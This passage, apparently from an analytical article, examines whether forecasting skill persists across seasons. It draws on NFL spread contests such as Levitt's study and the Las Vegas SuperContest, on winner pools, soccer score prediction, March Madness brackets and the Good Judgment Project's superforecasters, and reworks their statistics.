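People may also become better or worse at forecasting. If true skill in one season has a correlation of 0.8 with true skill in the next, the expected correlation between scores in the invented pool falls from 0.32 to 0.26 for consecutive seasons, and to about 0.1 for seasons five years apart. The Spearman–Brown formula would then overstate how well a long record predicts next year's score. Recent seasons should therefore count for more than old ones.

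It is hard to tell whether people improve with practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that each additional year of experience was associated with about 22 more points in a season when the overall winner scored 2,659. The managers may have learned from experience, but those who were already good may have been more likely to keep playing.

Some lasting advantages have little to do with judgement about the events. A colleague who forgets to submit 10 picks every season loses about 6.5 correct answers, or 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the standard deviation of skill in the invented pool. The other colleagues will beat this person year after year because they remember to submit their picks. An analyst can check for this by comparing success rates on only the games each person picked, as long as people didn't choose which games to skip.

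Copying can give someone an equally lasting advantage. A colleague who follows a good public model every week, like the Wharton winner who used a statistical rating, will probably keep beating people who rely on weaker judgement. The source of the advantage matters little to someone who only wants to predict next year's scores. To find out whether a person's judgement adds anything to the model, the analyst can enter the model in the pool and look only at the games where the person's pick differs from the model's. But someone who differs on 30 games a season would produce only 150 such picks in five years, and it takes about 190 to detect even a 60% success rate reliably.

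## Do people who pick against the point spread show lasting skill?

Knowing which teams are good is nearly useless for picking against the point spread, though it may be enough to win an office pool every year. In the contests that analysts have studied, early leaders did little or no better than other entrants in later weeks. But these contests were too short to detect the small advantage that even an excellent bettor would have.

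### Why the spread is a severe test

The spread reflects public information such as the teams' records, injuries and home advantage, so each side has about a 50% chance of covering it (doing better than the handicap requires). This makes games similarly hard to pick, so it matters less that entrants in many of these contests choose their own.

To get more than half their picks right, entrants must find games where the spread is wrong. In the NFL, final margins differ from an accurate spread with a standard deviation of roughly 13 points. If a spread is one point off, picking the undervalued team wins about 53% of the time. To reach 52.4%, the bettor's break-even rate, an entrant needs to find spreads that are off by about 0.8 points on average. Reaching 55% requires an average error of about 1.6 points.

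Differences in skill between people are easier to see when they predict results without a point spread. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) compared gamblers' predictions for matches in betting jackpots, which have no spread, and found significant differences in ability.

Bookmakers may also set a slightly wrong spread on purpose. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, studied an NFL contest and found that almost two-thirds of the picks in the median game were on the same side. This is evidence against the common view that bookmakers try to attract equal money on both sides. Entrants tended to pick the favourite, especially when it was playing away, and Levitt argues that bookmakers exploit this habit by making favourites give up slightly too many points. He estimates that this raises their expected gross profit from 5% to about 6.2% of the money bet.

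The tilt gives bettors a small opportunity. Visiting teams that were favourites covered the spread in only 46.7% of 1,483 games from 1980 to 2001. Always picking the home underdog in those games would therefore have won 53.3% of bets, slightly more than the 52.4% needed to break even. With that many games, luck gives the win rate a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been below 52.4%. Still, an entrant might beat 50% by knowing other bettors' habits, without any special knowledge of football.

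### Levitt's contest

An online bookmaker ran the contest during the 2001–02 season. Its 285 entrants each paid $250 and picked five of the 13 to 15 available games each week for 17 weeks. The winner received $42,750. Entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games, and 50.1% of the picks were correct.

Levitt first asked whether the entrants' totals varied more than luck would explain. Many entrants had missed some weeks, so he filled in the missing 18% of picks with simulated coin tosses. The resulting totals ranged from 30 to 56 correct picks out of 85. Coin tosses alone would be expected to produce a range of about 29 to 56. The totals also followed a bell curve, as they would if everyone were guessing.

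This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simulated picks contain no skill, which Levitt acknowledges biases the test towards finding none. His statistical tests also check the shape of the curve, not its width. If skill followed a bell curve too, the totals would have the same shape and only slightly more spread. For example, if true success rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard deviation of the totals would rise from 4.6 picks to only about 4.8. With 285 people, it varies by about 0.2 through chance alone.

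In his second test, Levitt checked whether entrants who had done well so far won more of their next picks. He ranked entrants each week from 0 (last place) to 1 (first place) by their success rate up to then, and used this rank to predict whether each new pick would win. The slope was −0.012, with a standard error of 0.015. This means the leader's predicted win rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the person in last place, a difference that chance could easily produce.

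The working paper's text and table don't match. The text describes an analysis of past success rates, in which a more flexible equation showed a statistically significant relationship and predicted that entrants who had won 60% so far would win 48.7% of their next picks. The table uses ranks, shows no significant relationship and gives a prediction of 49.0% for the top quarter. These may be results from two versions of the analysis, but the leaders did not do better in either. AcaWiki's *Why are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?* summarises the version published in 2004, which used the same contest and also found no evidence that some bettors were more skilled than others.

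### What Levitt's test could have missed

To interpret the slope, we need to know how large it would be if entrants did differ in skill. Levitt gave longer records more weight, so a typical record in the analysis contained about 50 picks. Over 50 picks, luck gives a success rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reliability of such a record is only 4/(4 + 50), or 0.07. The expected slope is then about

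3.4 × 0.02 × √0.07 ≈ 0.018

The factor of 3.4 is needed because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of skill, assuming an average success rate of 50%.

| Standard deviation of true success rates | Expected slope | Entrants out of 285 whose true rate exceeds 52.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.005 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.018 | 33 |
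| 3 percentage points | 0.040 | 61 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.098 | 90 |

The 95% confidence interval around Levitt's estimate runs from about −0.041 to 0.017, which is good evidence against the last two rows. The second row is just outside the interval, but a study of this size would detect that much skill only about a quarter of the time. The first row is well inside the interval. The contest could therefore have included a few people, perhaps a few dozen, who were able to make money from betting.

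Levitt's standard error may also be too small. It allows for correlation between one person's picks, but not between different people's picks on the same game, and about 80 people picked each game. If the leaders happened to pick the same teams in a few surprising games, those results would affect many picks at once.

The results are also uncertain because entrants who were doing badly often quit. Levitt notes that if the more skilled of them were more likely to continue, the low-ranked entrants who remained would be unusually good. That would make lasting skill harder to detect.

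### Leaders and stragglers in the SuperContest

Ken Pomeroy, who runs the basketball statistics site KenPom, made a simpler comparison using 515 entrants in the Las Vegas SuperContest. Before each of weeks five through nine, he took the top 25 and the bottom 25 in the standings, including ties, and recorded how each group did that week.

| | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 376 | 330 | 53.3% |
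| Bottom 25 | 390 | 359 | 52.1% |

The leaders did 1.2 percentage points better, but luck alone gives this difference a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Pomeroy adds that the leaders had more reason to try hard, since they could still win a large prize. He concludes that betting on the NFL is like playing slot machines.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The groups were chosen after only 20 to 40 picks, so they would differ little in skill even if skill mattered. If true success rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, we would expect the leaders to do better by about 1.7 points. The observed gap is closer to that than to zero, though it is consistent with both. The data do rule out the gap of nearly 10 points that we would expect if the standard deviation were 5 points.

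Pomeroy also expected about three coin-tossers to win at least 32 of their 45 picks, rather than the 1.7 given earlier. Two entrants did so, which is consistent with either figure. One of them, Iced Tea, shared the lead after nine weeks, but no entry of that name appears among the contest's winners from 2004 to 2016.

### Do SuperContest winners win again?

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas barista wins more than $900K in SuperContest* lists those 13 winning records. With ties counted as half a win, the winners averaged 57.4 out of 85. If every entry were picked by coin toss, the best score should be about 56 among the 328 entries in 2009 and about 58 among the 1,854 in 2016. The winners' scores are therefore about what we would expect from luck.

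The 2014 winner is an exception, with 64 wins, 20 losses and a tie. If all 1,854 entrants had tossed coins, the chance that at least one would do this well is only about 0.15%. Across 13 contests of that size, it is about 2%. The 2014 winner may well have had some skill, but also needed a lot of luck, because even someone with a true success rate of 60%, which would be extraordinary, would match that record in less than 1% of seasons.

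Repeat success is more informative than a single high score. An entrant called Fezzik won in both 2008 and 2009. In a field of 328, an average entry has a 0.3% chance of winning. The chance is about ten times as high, roughly 3%, for someone with a true success rate of 55% competing against coin-tossers. However, winners had 12 opportunities to repeat in this period. If every field had contained 328 equally skilled entries, at least one repeat would have occurred about 4% of the time.

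James Salinas, the 2015 winner, tied for third place in 2016. Mark Jorstad, the 2016 runner-up, had finished in the top 12 in 2013. But Damon Graham, the 2016 winner, had won only about half his picks in each of the previous two years. These examples come from a newspaper story about people who did well, and the story doesn't include a count of other successful entrants who returned and finished in the middle. A fair test would include the results of everyone who came back.

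Multiple entries make such a test harder. Graham had two entries in 2016, both tied for fourth before the last week. In the last week, he picked opposite sides of the same five games. One entry got all five right and won the contest, while the other got all five wrong. According to Westgate Resorts' *SuperContest® In Season Standings*, one person could have up to ten entries in 2025, so anyone comparing seasons would need to group the entries by person.

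### Longer records

SuperContest entrants also did no better overall than a coin flip in the six seasons from 2013 to 2018. This is true even though the figures exclude the about 20% of entrants who didn't submit picks in all 17 weeks, and who were probably somewhat worse on average.

Entrants in those seasons relied too much on teams' recent results, and the more successful entrants did so less. This might reflect real skill, or it could arise by chance if the same games are used to measure both success and reliance on recent results. Suppose teams that had won the previous week happened to do badly against the spread that season. Entrants who happened to avoid those teams would finish higher and also appear less biased, even if they had no lasting skill.

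Goldich's unpaid picks provide a longer record for one person. Of more than 1,000 picks, about 51.4% were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 54%, so we still can't tell whether Goldich is guessing or could make a profit.

Published statistical models have similar records. Against the Spread Blog's *Past Performance Is No Guarantee Of Future Results* compared four models with SuperContest spreads from 2016 to 2019. Their success rates ranged from 49.8% to 51.9%, and the blogger's own model did best. If each model picked every regular-season game, luck alone would give each rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. None of the rates clearly differs from 50%.

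### Spreads fixed days before the picks

Contest entrants have an advantage that ordinary bettors don't. The SuperContest that Pomeroy studied used Wednesday's spreads but accepted picks until Saturday. If a quarterback was injured on Thursday, the casino would change its spread for new bets, but contest entrants could still pick against Wednesday's, which Pomeroy compares to time travel.

Levitt found that the spread changed an average of 1.4 times in the five days before a game, usually by half a point. In about 90% of games, the spread at kick-off was within one point of Tuesday's. So in a typical week the spread would have moved by more than a point in only one or two games, but entrants pick just five games and can look for those.

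Suppose that each week an entrant finds two games where the contest spread is 1.5 points more generous to one team than the latest market spread, and three where it is half a point more generous. If the latest spreads are accurate, an entrant who picks those teams will be right about 52.8% of the time without knowing more about football than the market does. The same method would not make money at a casino, because the casino no longer offers the contest's older spreads.

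Graham said he based many of his winning picks in 2016 on how the spreads had moved. Following these moves is a skill that could last from year to year, but it relies on the market's judgement of the games.

Most entrants don't seem to gain much from spreads being fixed before picks are due. Those in Pomeroy's data were right 51.0% of the time, equivalent to an error of only about a third of a point in the spread. In Levitt's contest, the bookmaker fixed the spreads on Tuesday and accepted picks until Friday, but entrants won only 50.1% of their picks. Levitt's results held when he left out games in which the spread had moved substantially.

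The Circa Million, another Las Vegas contest, fixes its spreads on Thursday. RotoWire reported that early in one season, the contest's entrants had been right 46.4% of the time. This doesn't show that they picked worse than chance, because when thousands of people pick from the same few dozen games, a few losses by popular picks can bring down the overall average. The five most popular picks each week had won 6 games and lost 14.

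Old spreads also change few results. When RotoWire compared Circa's spreads with those at kick-off, the results differed only once. A one-point move matters only if the final margin falls in a very narrow range. Picking against old spreads therefore helps over a season, but too little to explain why one entrant finishes far ahead of another.

### A contest won by a published algorithm

Joseph Simmons won the Wharton contest, which he describes on Data Colada, by using the Massey-Peabody ratings for every pick. Cade Massey, a Wharton professor, and Rufus Peabody, a professional sports analyst, developed the ratings to estimate how many points better or worse than average each team was. The difference between two teams' ratings gives an expected margin to compare with the spread.

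Simmons ignored his own judgement for two reasons. His research had found that people picking against the spread choose favourites too often, because their first thought is about who will win the game. He also knew that statistical models usually forecast better than people do. As he expected, all his Wharton colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

His victory is still weak evidence that the ratings beat the market. Simmons says they beat it for an identifiable subset of games, but the contest required a pick for all 239. If the ratings were right 55% of the time for a quarter of the games and 50% for the rest, they would average about three more correct picks than coin-tossing, while the standard deviation due to luck would be nearly eight picks.

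If the ratings did have an advantage, most of the forecasting skill belonged to Massey and Peabody. Simmons could keep winning by following their ratings, but only until his colleagues did the same. They would then make the same picks and tie with him every year.

### The case for professional bettors

Contest results may be a poor measure of the best bettors' skill. A professional can choose to bet on only a few games, compare several bookmakers and wait for one to make a mistake. Bookmakers also act as though some customers can beat them.

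In 2024 and 2025, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission collected data on customers whose betting limits had been changed by bookmakers. It compared those limits with each customer's record against the closing line, which is the final odds or spread before a game. For example, someone who bets on the Patriots as 6.5-point favourites beats the closing line by a point if the spread closes at 7.5. Luck affects this measure much less than it affects wins and losses, because the measure doesn't depend on who covers the spread.

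The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have their betting limits lowered. On average, bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts. About 70% of these limited accounts could bet less than a quarter of the usual maximum.

This suggests that bookmakers, who have a financial reason to judge correctly, regard some people as persistently skilled. It doesn't show that those customers would have kept winning. The Commission says they tend to win, but it analyzed closing lines, not profits. A bettor can also beat the closing line by reacting quickly when one bookmaker is slow to change its odds, without forecasting games better than the market.

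In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf (2002) found that larger illegal bookmakers offered customers different prices depending on their betting patterns. Levitt cites Strumpf's argument that much of these businesses' internal structure exists to protect them from talented bettors. If so, a small number of professionals could be successful even though ordinary contest entrants lack skill.

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) shows how a bettor might profit without knowing much about the sport. The researchers estimated the chances in soccer matches from bookmakers' own odds. Betting when a bookmaker offered odds that were too generous would have returned 3.5% on 56,435 past matches, far more than luck could explain. They then made 265 real bets and earned 8.5%, but that could easily be luck, since the standard deviation for so few bets is about 7 percentage points. Bookmakers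 began to limit the researchers' stakes, in one case to about $24.

Some of the most suggestive evidence from football comes from Jay Kornegay, a bookmaking executive at the casino that runs the SuperContest. He won the Las Vegas Review-Journal's small contest for the second time in three years. The newspaper's *SuperBook VP hits on 70% of picks to win Review-Journal NFL Challenge* gives his record as 59 wins, 25 losses and 6 ties. Someone picking by coin toss would win at least 59 of 84 decided picks about once in 7,500 seasons. The evidence is weaker than this figure implies, because there are many such contests and an exceptional record is more likely to make the news. But it fits Levitt's suggestion that the people who are best at predicting games may work for bookmakers.

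Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, provide much larger samples. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of them made persistent profits. According to CXO Advisory, the researchers compared each account's trades with the results of buying and selling at random, which helped separate skill from luck. Polymarket traders chose their own questions and could trade on private information, so the 3% figure may not apply to football.

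Even if a few entrants had lasting skill, the football contests would probably not reveal it. Suppose 3% of Levitt's 285 entrants, or eight or nine people, had a true success rate of 55% and everyone else was guessing. The expected slope in his analysis would be about 0.003, a fifth of its standard error.

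## What do winner pools, brackets and score-prediction games show?

Without a handicap, knowing which team is better helps entrants pick winners, so well-informed entrants can beat the others year after year, even if they know no more than the betting market. Suppose the market's favourite wins 66% of NFL games, and entrants sometimes pick the underdog with no special insight into when to do so. Someone who picks the favourite 95% of the time will get about 64% right, and someone who picks it 80% of the time will get about 60% right. Over 272 games, the first will finish ahead of the second in about 95% of seasons, but both will usually lose to anyone who always picks the favourite.

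Riley, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Betting on Australian Rules Football*, set out to test expert tipsters' accuracy and their betting returns separately. Gambling Harm Support SA's *Can Expert Tipsters beat Randomness?* quotes the researchers' warning that success in the tea-room tipping competition doesn't mean someone will win money by betting.

### Experts and statistical systems in the NFL

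The large study of NFL forecasts mentioned in the first section is *The comparative accuracy of judgmental and model forecasts of American football games* (Song, Boulier and Stekler, 2007). It covers about 31,000 predictions by 70 experts and by statistical systems, most of which rate teams by their past results. The experts and the systems each picked 62% of winners, four percentage points fewer than the market. Always picking the home team would have been right 61% of the time in the 1994 to 2000 seasons, so the average expert probably did little better than that rule.

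In the simple model above, someone who picks the favourite in seven games out of eight is right 62% of the time. Real experts probably pick the underdog in more than one game in eight, but mostly in close games, where doing so lowers their success rate less.

Stekler and colleagues report that the systems' accuracy varied less than the experts'. This could be because people differ more in skill than the systems do, or because the systems use similar data and make many of the same picks, which would keep their scores close together.

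*Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games* (Montgomery and Lee, 2021) compared 71 media experts with novices over the 256 games of the 2017 season. Each expert predicted at least 253 games. The novices were 100 new online participants each week, so Montgomery and Lee created artificial season-long records by joining the predictions of one randomly chosen novice from each week.

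| | Games right out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Media consensus | 172 (67%) |
| Average expert | 160 (62%) |
| Majority vote of novices | 158 (62%) |
| Average novice | 146 (57%) |
| Always picking the home team | 140 (55%) |

The experts were clearly better as a group, but it is harder to say how much they differed from each other. The middle 90% got between 147 and 172 games right, which is almost exactly the range luck alone would produce among equally skilled people who picked independently. But the experts shared many picks, so luck should have spread their scores less. Some of the spread therefore probably came from skill or lasting habits. Only about one expert in 20 did as well as the consensus.

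Montgomery and Lee also measured how strongly people favoured the home team, the team with the better record and the media consensus, after allowing for how hard each game was to predict. Experts favoured them by close to the amount that would have made their picks most accurate. Novices favoured them too little. Underweighting the team's record lost them more than ten correct picks, and so did underweighting the consensus. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore come from consistently using facts that anyone could look up.

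A blogger's analysis of 133 expert pickers in 2015 suggests that the clearest differences are at the bottom. grainworldsand's *Sports* (2016) compared their records with a simulation in which everyone had a 60.5% chance of getting each game right. The best picker got nearly 67% right, which was within the simulated range. A few did far worse than the simulation. One got about 40% right, nearly seven standard deviations below average. That is worse than guessing, so something besides poor judgement may have contributed, such as missing picks or a deliberate preference for underdogs.

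When the blogger left out everyone below 53%, the remaining records were closer together than the simulated ones, probably because experts tend to go along with the consensus. The simulation assumed independent picks, so it overstated the role of luck in the real scores and can't rule out moderate differences in skill among the better pickers.

### Newspaper tipsters and television pundits

In soccer, an even simpler baseline is to always pick the home team, which wins about 45% of English Premier League matches. Forrest and Simmons (2000) found in *Forecasting sport* that British newspaper tipsters did better than random picks but worse than this baseline. Stekler and colleagues conclude that such tips have little value and that the tipsters did not use public information properly.

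The tips still contained some information. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, note that combining them with betting odds gave better forecasts than the odds alone. Amor and Griffiths, in *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, studied five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne. Most passed simple tests of accuracy, but only two seemed to add information of their own.

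The former player Mark Lawrenson, who forecast Premier League matches for the BBC, has a much longer record. eightyfivepoints' *How are Lawrenson and Merson beating the market?* (2017) examined 2,240 of his forecasts over six seasons. He got 52% of results right, against 54% for the bookmakers' favourites. In a winner pool, he would probably have lost to someone who always picked the favourite. But betting £1 on each of his forecasts, at the best odds from four bookmakers, would have made an average profit of about 8%.

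This is because Lawrenson predicted draws, which bookmakers almost never make the most likely result. He chose a draw in a quarter of matches, and about a third of those predictions were correct. If a match has a 40% chance of a home win and a 33% chance of a draw, predicting the draw is less likely to be correct than predicting the home win. But if a winning £1 bet on the draw pays back £3.50, the expected return is about £1.16.

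To test whether this was luck, the blogger shuffled Lawrenson's forecasts among the matches in each season 10,000 times. Only about one shuffle in 500 did as well as the real forecasts. However, shuffled forecasts ignore which team is stronger, so they are easier to beat than the market. A more direct check is to compare the 8% profit with how much returns vary by luck. For this many bets, the average return has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the profit is still hard to explain by chance. The case for skill is weaker if people mainly write about pundits whose records are surprising.

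*Expert performance and crowd wisdom* (Butler, Butler and Eakins, 2020) also found that former professional players forecast matches better than laypeople over three Premier League seasons. Betting on the former players' forecasts made money, while betting on the laypeople's lost money. Few former players publish forecasts for every match, so some of this evidence may come from the same people.

### 150 people and 380 matches

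The Superbru study by Singleton and colleagues comes closest to a full fixed-outcome contest, because all 150 players forecast all 380 matches of the 2017–18 season. The researchers sampled them at random from the players who completed the season. Most players drop out, so those sampled were probably keener than the average player.

| | Worst player | Median | Best player | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
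| Correct results | 35.5% | 49.9% | 55.0% | 2.65 points |
| Exact scores | 5.5% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 1.56 points |
| Total game points | 208 | 300.75 | 350.5 | 19.5 |

Very simple strategies would have done nearly as well as the typical player. Forecasting a 1–0 home win in every match would have earned about 290 points, only 11 fewer than the median. Forecasting 1–1 every time would have got the exact score right in 11.8% of matches, more often than the median player did, but it would have earned few points because most matches aren't draws. Players preferred more eventful scores. They forecast a 2–1 home win 15% of the time and 0–0 only 1.5% of the time, but each happened in 8% of matches.

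If the players had been equally skilled and had picked independently, luck would have given their share of correct results a standard deviation of 2.56 percentage points, almost the same as the actual 2.65. As in the NFL, shared picks make this comparison misleading. The Kuder–Richardson formula corrects for them, and the published figures are detailed enough to use it. The share of players who got a match right averaged 49.55%, with a standard deviation of 34.65 points across matches, so

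Σpq = 380 × (0.4955 − 0.4955² − 0.3465²) ≈ 49

The players' totals had a variance of about 101, which gives a reliability of about 0.51. Lasting differences between players therefore seem to account for about half of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points in their true success rates.

Much of this comes from the worst player, whose success rate was 14 percentage points below average. If success rates followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 150 players would each be about 7 points from the average. The best player was only 5.5 points above it. Without the worst player, the reliability falls to about 0.40 and the standard deviation of true success rates to about 1.5 points.

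So good pickers also differ from one another, but less than poor pickers do. With a reliability of 0.40, we should expect the best player to get about 52% right in another season. That is better than most other players but below the 54% that bookmakers' favourites achieved in the six seasons before this one. A ceiling near the market's accuracy would explain why good players' scores are so similar.

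Exact scores are a poorer measure of skill. The same formula gives them a reliability of only about 0.22, even though the game awards most points for them and bases its cash prizes on them. All these estimates come from a single season, so some of the apparent skill may be habits that happened to suit that season. For example, players who rarely forecast draws would have looked better in a season with few draws.

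### Second thoughts

Superbru players can change a forecast until kick-off, but Singleton and colleagues found that these changes made forecasts less likely to be exactly right. Players revised 6.3% of their forecasts. Of these, 7.7% had the exact score after revision, compared with 9.2% before. The original versions were about as accurate as forecasts that players never changed, so the matches with revised forecasts don't seem to have been harder to predict.

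The typical revision came about a minute after the first forecast, too soon for much news to have arrived. Players who lowered a team's predicted goals tended to improve that part of the forecast, while those who raised them tended to make it worse. When players changed the predicted result as well as the score, about 36% of their predicted results were right both before and after the revision.

Revisions explain very little of the gap between good and bad players. Players lost about 0.05 game points per revision and revised 24 forecasts on average, so the average loss over a season was just over one point. About a third of players did better with their revised forecasts, but none had revised enough of them for the improvement to be statistically significant.

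### Why a bracket is a small test

A March Madness bracket contains 63 predictions but provides much less evidence of skill than 63 separate picks would, partly because of how it is scored. A common system gives 1 point for each correct first-round pick and doubles the value each round, so the final is worth 32 points, as much as all 32 first-round games combined.

Squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares gives the number of equally weighted games that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The weights add up to 192 points and their squares to 2,016, so the answer is 192²/2,016, or about 18 games, if the games are equally uncertain and independent.

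The picks are closely linked, which lowers the number further. An entrant who predicts a champion must pick that team to win six games, and those six picks are worth 63 points, a third of the total. If the team loses its first game, the entrant gets none of those points.

Luck also affects scores more in the late rounds. Suppose an entrant has a 75% chance of getting each first-round game right and a 20% chance of naming the champion. The standard deviation due to luck is about 2.4 points for the whole first round and 12.8 points for the final alone. An entrant who is much better at picking first-round games can therefore easily lose to someone who happened to choose the right champion.

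Bracket entrants also have to predict which teams will meet. Stekler and colleagues cite several studies in which the higher-ranked team won about 70% of tournament games, but the calculated brackets described earlier had only about 58% of winners right.

### Does knowing more about a sport help?

Tina Kiesler and colleagues gave people a 25-question test on basketball and compared their scores with how well they picked tournament winners. According to Significance, accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the most knowledgeable people were the worst pickers. Kiesler's team asked people why they made their picks and concluded that the experts relied too much on specific facts and too little on base rates, such as how often a team had won.

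*Significance* doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise the curve is. Even a large group would be picking the same few games. If the best-informed participants had all picked an underdog because they'd heard it was dangerous, and it lost, they would all score worse. But the team found the same general pattern in other sports, which makes a single unlucky tournament a less likely explanation.

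An experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999), which Significance also describes, fits Kiesler's account. Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the 1995 and 1996 tournaments. Those told to list reasons for their picks got 65.2% right, and those told to follow their intuition got 70.4%. The betting market's favourites won 78.1%. But the experiment covers only 16 games, and the groups differed by less than half a game per person in each tournament.

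In the NFL comparison, by contrast, experts beat novices. The findings are compatible if knowledge helps people who combine it with base rates but harms those who use it instead of base rates. Montgomery and Lee found that their experts did use base rates well. They also cite a study in which Turkish participants who knew little about English soccer often picked the team they had heard of, and were about as accurate as better-informed British participants. Successful teams tend to be famous, so recognising a name is a rough way to find the favourite.

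Some studies that found no benefit from knowledge covered too few matches to show much. In *Effects of expertise on football betting*, experts did no better than other people over ten international matches. Over ten matches, the number of correct predictions one person makes has a standard deviation of about 1.5 from luck alone, while someone who is 5 percentage points more accurate would average only half a correct prediction more.

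Confidence seems to be an even poorer guide to success than knowledge. *Is your March Madness bracket really better than mine?* (Kwak, 2016) describes an experiment with 81 college students, about half of whom filled in a bracket while the rest only imagined doing so. After adjusting for experience and knowledge, Kwak's team found that the students who had filled one in were more confident of winning.

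In a second study, basketball fans entered a mock contest on the 2011 tournament. Those who were more confident of finishing in the top 10% were no more accurate than the others, but said they would bet an average of $22.95 on their brackets, compared with $8.85 for the others. Kwak doesn't say how many fans took part. The 2011 tournament was also a poor one for finding differences in skill, as three national basketball analysts who each predicted the last four teams got only one pick right between them.

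### Do the same people win year after year?

A pool that kept the same entrants for many years would show directly whether individuals' forecasting skill persists. One candidate is Monash University's contest on Australian rules football, in which entrants state the probability that a team will win (Monash University, *Footy tipping for fence sitters*, 2016). David Dowe started it in 1995 with eight entrants and still ran it in 2016. The university has published rankings for every season from 1998 to 2025.

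Those 28 lists could show whether people who do well one year tend to do well the next, but nobody seems to have published a year-to-year correlation for Monash or for the other winner pools and score-prediction games described here. The closest figure is the correlation of 0.42 between seasons in Fantasy Premier League, mentioned earlier, but that game has no fixed question set. If the reliability of 0.4 to 0.5 on Superbru reflects stable skill, players' scores there should correlate about as strongly from one season to the next.

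Online tipster communities have long records, though their members choose what to predict. Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips by 4,995 randomly chosen members of Oddsportal, a site that ranks people by the returns on their tips. In events with more than one tip, betting on any outcome that most tipsters backed made an average profit of 1.3%, while betting on every outcome in the data lost 2.3%.

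They then counted only tipsters whose past returns were above the median for those tipping on the same event. Following the majority of this group returned 1.1%, no better than following everyone. This is only weak evidence that past success doesn't last, because the test could easily have missed moderate skill. The average tipster had about 360 tips, and over that many tips luck gives returns a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. If tipsters' true returns had a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the better half by past returns would raise the expected return by only about half a point, while luck gives each of the two average returns being compared a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Tipsters can also see and copy earlier tips, which would make the two groups more alike.

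Williams (2012) had a similar problem in *Spotting The Wisdom In The Crowds*, which used about half a million tennis tips from 2,000 people. Williams trained computer programs on the tipsters' past behaviour to judge which new tips to trust. The programs could identify tips that were likely to be right, but making a significant profit from those tips was much harder because the odds on likely winners are short.

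## Do forecasters of world events and the economy show lasting skill?

Tournaments on world events provide some of the best evidence that certain people keep forecasting better than others, though it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from skill they already had. Panels of professional economists show much less sign of lasting skill, at least among their best members.

### The Good Judgment Project

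Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives examples of the questions, such as one about the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Each group could use any method, and the one with the best Brier score won.

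The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the contest. It recruited thousands of volunteers online. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that 83% were men, about three quarters were US citizens and their average age was 40. The volunteers gave probabilities and could change them until a question closed.

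A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the project ranked people at the end of each season, using Brier scores for those who stated probabilities and earnings for those who traded in its prediction markets. It called the top 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next season.

The 2% cut-off is arbitrary. In *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, an online discussion, several people point out that there is no evidence of a sudden jump in ability at that level. One compares superforecasters to NBA players, who are far better at basketball than most people but only slightly better than the best players outside the league.

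### Results in later seasons

The project chose its superforecasters based on one season's results and then scored them on new questions, so their later scores are a fair test of whether success lasts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row.

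Kokotajlo cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* as finding a correlation of 0.65 between one year's results and the next year's across all forecasters, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The best forecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, had a Brier score of 0.07, compared with about 0.27 for giving every possible answer an equal chance. Over all four years, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead.

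In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. They found that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

A correlation of 0.65 is well above the 0.42 between seasons in Fantasy Premier League. If people's skill stayed the same, lasting differences between them accounted for about 65% of the variance in a season's scores. Top scorers should still regress a lot toward the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% finish an average of about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and we should expect them to average about 1.6 above it the next year, with about 27% of them making the top 2% again.

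The reported 70% is much higher. For that many to repeat through their own skill alone, the correlation between seasons would have to be about 0.95. The two figures may use different measures, the best forecasters may stand out more than they would on a bell curve, or something may have helped the superforecasters after their selection.

### Prior skill or elite teams?

Superforecasters gained new team-mates, a flattering title and probably more motivation. *Superforecasters*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their team-mates questions. According to Kokotajlo, even ordinary teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

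A gain of about 0.9 standard deviations would lift 70% of the superforecasters over the previous year's cut-off. It would also return the group's average to about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly where it started. The group could therefore have regressed to the mean as much as expected, and the benefits of the elite teams could have offset the fall.

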